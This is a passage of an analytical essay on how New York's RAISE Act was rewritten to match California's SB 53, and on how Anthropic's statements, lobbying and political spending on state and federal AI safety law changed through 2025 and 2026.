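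Andreessen Horowitz backed two of the groups campaigning against the bill. The American Innovators Network sent New Yorkers text messages urging them to oppose the bill, and according to Lapowsky, it spent more than $300,000 that year opposing AI regulation in the state. Leading the Future, a political committee also funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against Bores, who was running for Congress, and launched an advertisement attacking him and the RAISE Act in the same week that Hochul sent her proposal.

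One person who had read the proposal told Lapowsky that the committee had probably "scared" Hochul, but called this a gut reaction. Hochul's spokeswoman said donations had no effect on government decisions. Hochul had also received money from the other side. An October fundraiser that Bores co-hosted raised nearly $250,000 for her campaign, so the fundraisers alone don't explain her choice.

Gounardes took part in the negotiations, which makes his account better evidence. He told the Public Press that he had felt "a lot of pressure from the VC community". He also said that Hochul's office had insisted on following California and that the sponsors could not persuade it otherwise.

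None of these accounts names Anthropic among those who pressed for the rewrite. Axios reported that "AI companies and startups" had urged New York to follow SB 53 more closely, but did not identify them. The negotiations were private, so Anthropic may have taken part, but there is specific evidence only about the other groups.

### Whether the sponsors won

Gounardes told City & State that the result was "the strongest law in the country". Bores said the sponsors had moved the bill "beyond SB 53" and shown that California's law was only a first step. Dayen, writing before the final deal, called Hochul's proposal a "gutting" of the bill. The Public Press judged the amendment itself in much the same way, estimating that the provisions taken from SB 53 were about 95 per cent identical to California's text.

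The two sides were comparing the law with different things. The sponsors' claim is right if the law is compared with SB 53, though the margin is small. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, called the differences "minor but meaningful", while Berman and Oberfield thought New York's law went no further in substance. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by lawyers at Morrison Foerster, described the two frameworks as identical, which suggests that changing "approaches" to "handles" may not achieve much. California's law also protects whistleblowers, and New York's has no equivalent section.

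The most important addition is probably DIGIT's rulemaking power, which Davis Wright Tremaine contrasted with the narrower powers of California's agency. DIGIT may consider new reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. It could perhaps use that power to require developers to report stolen weights before anyone is hurt, although a company might argue in court that this went beyond the legislature's definition of a critical safety incident.

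The critics are right if they are comparing the amended text with the June one. The bill the legislature passed in June could have stopped a dangerous release and given the state early warning of a theft, and the amended text does neither. "Gutted" fairly describes the changes to those provisions, but it overstates the change to the whole law, which still requires companies to publish their safety plans and follow them.

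Gounardes said in January that he was happy with the outcome but did not consider the conversation over. By November 2026 New York had a proposal for a second RAISE Act. It would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and might limit the computing power AI companies use (StateScoop, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026). Later that month Hochul said AI regulation would be a key topic of her next State of the State address (Wilson, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*, 2026).

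## Anthropic's statements of support and how they were received

Anthropic registered to lobby in New York for the first time in July 2025, a month after the legislature passed the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). By then, companies that wanted changes to the bill had to seek them in the negotiations with Hochul. The registration doesn't show that Anthropic did so. Other large technology companies were also spending more on lobbying New York about AI, and Bloomberg Government thought the industry was preparing for the 2026 session.

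Anthropic seems to have said nothing publicly about the RAISE Act between Clark's thread in June and the signing on 19 December. It published two long statements on AI law in those months, and neither mentions New York. In August 2024, by contrast, it wrote to Newsom about SB 1047 before he decided whether to sign it. No similar letter to Hochul is publicly known.

### The endorsement of SB 53

On 8 September 2025, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse California's SB 53, KQED reported. The bill could still have failed because large business and technology groups opposed it, both houses had only until that Friday to pass it, and Newsom had vetoed its predecessor.

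Anthropic said that it would rather have federal rules than a patchwork of state ones, but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It liked SB 53 because it relied on disclosure and avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Anthropic already did most of what the bill required, publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy and detailed reports on its models, and it said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. It still wanted a law because developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. If disclosure was compulsory, no company could gain an advantage by disclosing less.

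That is a reasonable argument for writing existing practices into law, since a company can drop a voluntary practice as soon as a rival does. Because the law requires little new, endorsing it committed Anthropic to few additional burdens.

Amodei told KQED that the company had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047. He thought its precise tests were too rigid for such a fast-moving field and would soon have been out of date. Clark made nearly the opposite complaint about the RAISE Act, that its key definitions were too broad or unclear. A company can consistently hold both views if it wants to write its own safety standard and have the state hold it to that standard, which is how SB 53 works. But together the two objections leave legislators little room to impose a safety duty of their own, because a precise duty would be too rigid and a general one too vague.

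Anthropic did not think SB 53 was the last word. It named three things to improve:

- The threshold of 10²⁶ operations might miss some powerful models.
- Developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards.
- Regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changed.

New York's amended text later partly addressed the second and third of these by strengthening the wording on safety plans and giving DIGIT rulemaking power. There is no evidence that Anthropic asked New York for either change, but both were consistent with what it had said in September.

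### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Samin thought Anthropic was working against regulation, but David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused it of wanting regulation for selfish reasons. In October 2025 he was replying to an essay Clark had just published, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", which argued that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in Axios' *New AI battle*. Regulatory capture is when a company or industry bends regulation to serve itself at the public's expense.

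The quarrel was partly about state laws, according to Axios. The White House had backed the ten-year moratorium on them, which Anthropic had called "too blunt." After the moratorium failed, Anthropic had endorsed SB 53.

On 21 October, Amodei (2025) responded in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, without naming Sacks. He wrote that Anthropic agreed with the Trump administration on much of AI policy and had opposed only one provision of the president's policy bill, the moratorium, which the Senate had rejected 99 to 1. He said Anthropic still wanted a national standard and had backed SB 53 because it could not wait for Congress. He answered the suggestion that the company wanted to harm startups by saying that tens of thousands of them were its customers. He added that SB 53's safety-plan rules exempted companies with less than $500 million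 in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had "proposed an early version" of that exemption.

The exemption is good evidence against the idea that Anthropic backed SB 53 to burden small rivals. Anthropic had argued for a threshold that exempted startups but still covered Anthropic, whose revenue was then running at about $7 billion a year. Clark's June thread is further evidence, because a company hoping that regulation would crush startups had no reason to complain that New York's bill put smaller companies at risk.

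A weaker form of Sacks's charge, that SB 53 would give Anthropic an advantage, is harder to dismiss because Anthropic already did most of what it required. But the advantage over other large developers would be small if they were already doing much the same, as Anthropic said they were. Amodei had told KQED that the company didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" doing so.

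Axios also raised the question of hypocrisy on both sides, since Sacks came from Silicon Valley money and Anthropic was raising and spending billions to advance the technology it said people should fear. That is a fair question about motives, but answering it wouldn't settle whether SB 53 or the RAISE Act was a good law.

Amodei's statement did not mention New York, but it matters there because Hochul's proposal replaced the sponsors' threshold, which was based on computing costs, with the $500 million revenue threshold. Anthropic therefore helped shape one of the main provisions of New York's law through its influence on California's, whether or not it ever lobbied Hochul. The sponsors' threshold would have covered more low-revenue developers, including, as City & State noted, companies in countries such as China.

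### The comments on signing day

When Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, told The New York Times that two of the country's largest states now had AI transparency laws, which showed the importance of safety, and that Congress should build on those laws.

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, gave the newspaper a similar comment, which Andrews quoted in full in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Lehane said OpenAI still thought a single national standard was best, but that the combination of New York and California was "a big step in the right direction". Andrews understood both companies to support the law and to see similar rules in two large states as good for AI policy overall.

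Heck's comment was slightly warmer towards the state laws, since she presented them as something for Congress to build on, while Lehane began with OpenAI's preference for a national standard. The comments were otherwise similar, and both welcomed New York's law chiefly as a companion to California's. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that AI lobbyists had made a related argument during the negotiations, that states should have uniform rules so the industry knew what to expect.

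Some opponents of the June text accepted the rewritten act. Tech:NYC praised Hochul's leadership on the day she signed it. *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported that Leading the Future, the political committee that campaigned against Bores, had opposed his original bill but went along with the modified version. An organisation's approval of the rewritten act is therefore weak evidence of what it thought of the June text.

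Heck's December comment went further than a conditional offer to support an amended version, because she publicly praised the law on the company's behalf, but it was not a formal endorsement. A formal endorsement backs a specific text, and Gounardes did not introduce the bill containing the agreed changes until 8 January. Anthropic also does not appear to have published anything on the RAISE Act like its September announcement on SB 53, in which it gave its reasons and asked legislators to pass the bill. "Support" is therefore a fairer word for the comment than "endorsement", which makes it sound more considered, and more useful to the sponsors, than it was.

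### Why Anthropic spoke in favour

One explanation for Anthropic's support is that the bill changed to match positions the company already held. In June 2025 Amodei had said that states could pass narrow disclosure laws until Congress acted, and Clark had asked for state bills focused on transparency. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, and in December New York replaced its own bill with a text almost the same as SB 53.

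Despite Clark's complaints, the amended text kept the 72-hour deadline and added no right to cure. It also left out the whistleblower protections that Anthropic had praised in California's bill. These differences matter, but much less than the removal of the deployment ban and the narrower definition of an incident.

Another possibility is that the company changed its mind. The main evidence is that in December it accepted two features that Clark had criticised in June. However, if its view on the need for a right to cure softened, it had done so by September, when it endorsed SB 53, which has none either. On the larger questions, its position hardly changed during 2025. Amodei's essay in June, the SB 53 endorsement and his October statement all combine a preference for federal rules with support for state transparency laws in the meantime. Nobody at Anthropic appears to have withdrawn Clark's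 objections or praised the stricter provisions of the June text.

Anthropic may also have spoken up because the law was going to pass anyway. It commented when Hochul signed, after months of apparent silence in which its support might have helped the sponsors. By then praise could not affect her decision, and it put the company on the winning side. The legislature still had to pass the chapter amendment, but New York's legislature reliably passes these. OpenAI's nearly identical comment strengthens this explanation, because it suggests that a large developer could welcome the law without any special commitment to regulation.

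Speaking up carried some risk, because Trump had signed his order against state AI laws only eight days earlier and Anthropic was already in a public dispute with Sacks. Anthropic had also endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, when the bill still faced opposition and could have failed, so certainty of passage cannot explain that endorsement.

The change in the bill best explains why Anthropic approved of the law, and the certainty of passage helps explain why it waited until December and then said so little. A change of mind adds little to these explanations, at least for 2025. The evidence doesn't show what Anthropic would have said if Hochul had signed the June text unchanged. It might have repeated Clark's concerns or decided, as it did with SB 1047, that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

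### What Anthropic wanted in 2026

In a June 2026 proposal called the Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic wrote that several recent state laws required developers to describe and publish their safety practices, and that it "has supported these laws". It named California and New York as states with such requirements.

That is accurate for the final New York law, though it leaves out the company's concerns about the June text. WIRED went further the next month, crediting Anthropic with "securing" transparency requirements in both states over opposition from much of Silicon Valley. That fits California, where the company backed the bill before it passed. For New York, the public record consists of Clark's criticisms, a lobbying registration and one comment after the decision.

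By then Anthropic was urging states to pass tougher laws. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that the laws of 2025 had been an important start, but that transparency and self-reporting were "no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems. He said policy had to keep pace with what the models could do. A year earlier, Clark had said that state bills should be narrowly focused on transparency, and a bill that followed Fernandez's advice would not meet that standard.

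Anthropic explained the change in the framework, writing that its Claude Mythos Preview model had that year found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. It concluded that developers should have to submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security, and that government should have legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. This position is consistent with Amodei's argument in 2025 that disclosure would help legislators judge whether anything more was needed. But it also brought the company closer to parts of the June text that New York had dropped.

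| | June text (2025) | Amended text (2026) | Anthropic's framework (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion spent on AI research and development |
| Computing threshold for a model | 10²⁶ operations, with an exception for distilled models | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
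| Dangerous deployments | Banned | No ban | Government can block or deter them |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Tied to global annual revenue, rising with repeated violations |

The spending test would cover a developer that spends billions on research but has almost no revenue, which the revenue test alone leaves out. Penalties tied to revenue could also be far larger than the ones Clark criticised. For a company with $7 billion in annual revenue, a penalty of half a per cent would be $35 million, more than the June text's highest fine. The framework's thresholds are still much more lenient for small developers than a $100 million spending threshold, so Anthropic had not simply accepted the sponsors' original bill.

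The June text of the RAISE Act would have let New York stop a release through its attorney general and the courts. Anthropic thinks only the federal government should have that power, though Fernandez told WIRED that this was an evolving conversation. The Trump administration had recently ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most powerful models, and Anthropic had taken them offline for everyone. It responded that governments should block deployments only through a fair and transparent evaluation process.

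Fernandez defended the $500 million revenue threshold, saying it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". Maxwell Zeff, who interviewed him, was less sure, noting that Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Mistral had each raised billions of dollars and might reach such thresholds soon. He thought Anthropic should instead argue that any company able to build a powerful model should follow the same rules, because the risks are the same. This argument resembled Bores's case for a threshold based on computing costs.

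Anthropic also became more protective of state laws. On 10 June it told Congress not to block them without first passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). In 2025 Amodei had wanted a federal transparency standard to supersede state rules. Under the new framework, a federal law could supersede them only if it was at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal, and states could still regulate matters the law did not cover, such as child safety.

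A Massachusetts state senate proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, a stricter requirement than the annual audit that New York's legislators removed from the RAISE Act before passing it. The proposal put Anthropic at odds with other large technology companies, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic and OpenAI had sounded almost alike on state law in December 2025, and their disagreement over the proposal is better evidence of a difference between them than anything they told The New York Times.

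### Money for Bores

In June 2025, Bores called parts of Clark's thread misleading. A year later, groups that Anthropic partly funded were spending heavily to support his campaign for Congress.

He was running in the Democratic primary of 23 June 2026 for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $7.6 million opposing him through a subsidiary, while groups partly funded by Anthropic spent more than $10 million supporting him, according to Brown and colleagues. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged about $3.5 million more.

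The headline on their article overstated Anthropic's role by crediting the company itself with spending $10 million to rescue Bores. More than $6 million of the spending came through a subsidiary of Public First, a political committee run by the former congressman Brad Carson. Carson said his enterprise had raised $30 million from non-governmental organisations before Anthropic gave it $20 million. On those figures, Anthropic had supplied two-fifths of the first $50 million, which is a large share but doesn't make Public First a mere front for the company.

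Bores's rivals used the spending against him. One of them, Jack Schlossberg, said Bores was caught in "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores answered that the contest was between people who wanted to regulate powerful companies and people who did not. Carson made much the same point and added that he was comfortable with Bores's main rival, Micah Lasher, who had also supported the RAISE Act.

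Anthropic's $20 million donation is stronger evidence of commitment than Heck's comment, because the sum is substantial and it went to a group created to oppose Leading the Future, the industry's largest anti-regulation committee. But it is weak evidence of what Anthropic thought of the June text. By 2026 the law in force was the version Anthropic liked, and a donor could want to protect the law's author from Leading the Future without agreeing with everything he had first proposed.

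Anthropic and Bores later disagreed over federal legislation, despite the spending. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a leaked draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) linked to a post by Bores as one of many criticisms of the draft. Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival federal bill, and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they already were. He thought it read as though Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

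Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), who had strongly supported the RAISE Act under the name thezvi, accepted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company would not put its ideal law in such a draft. But he thought that offering this one as a starting point showed Anthropic was willing to accept too weak a compromise. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company said it would revise the bill.
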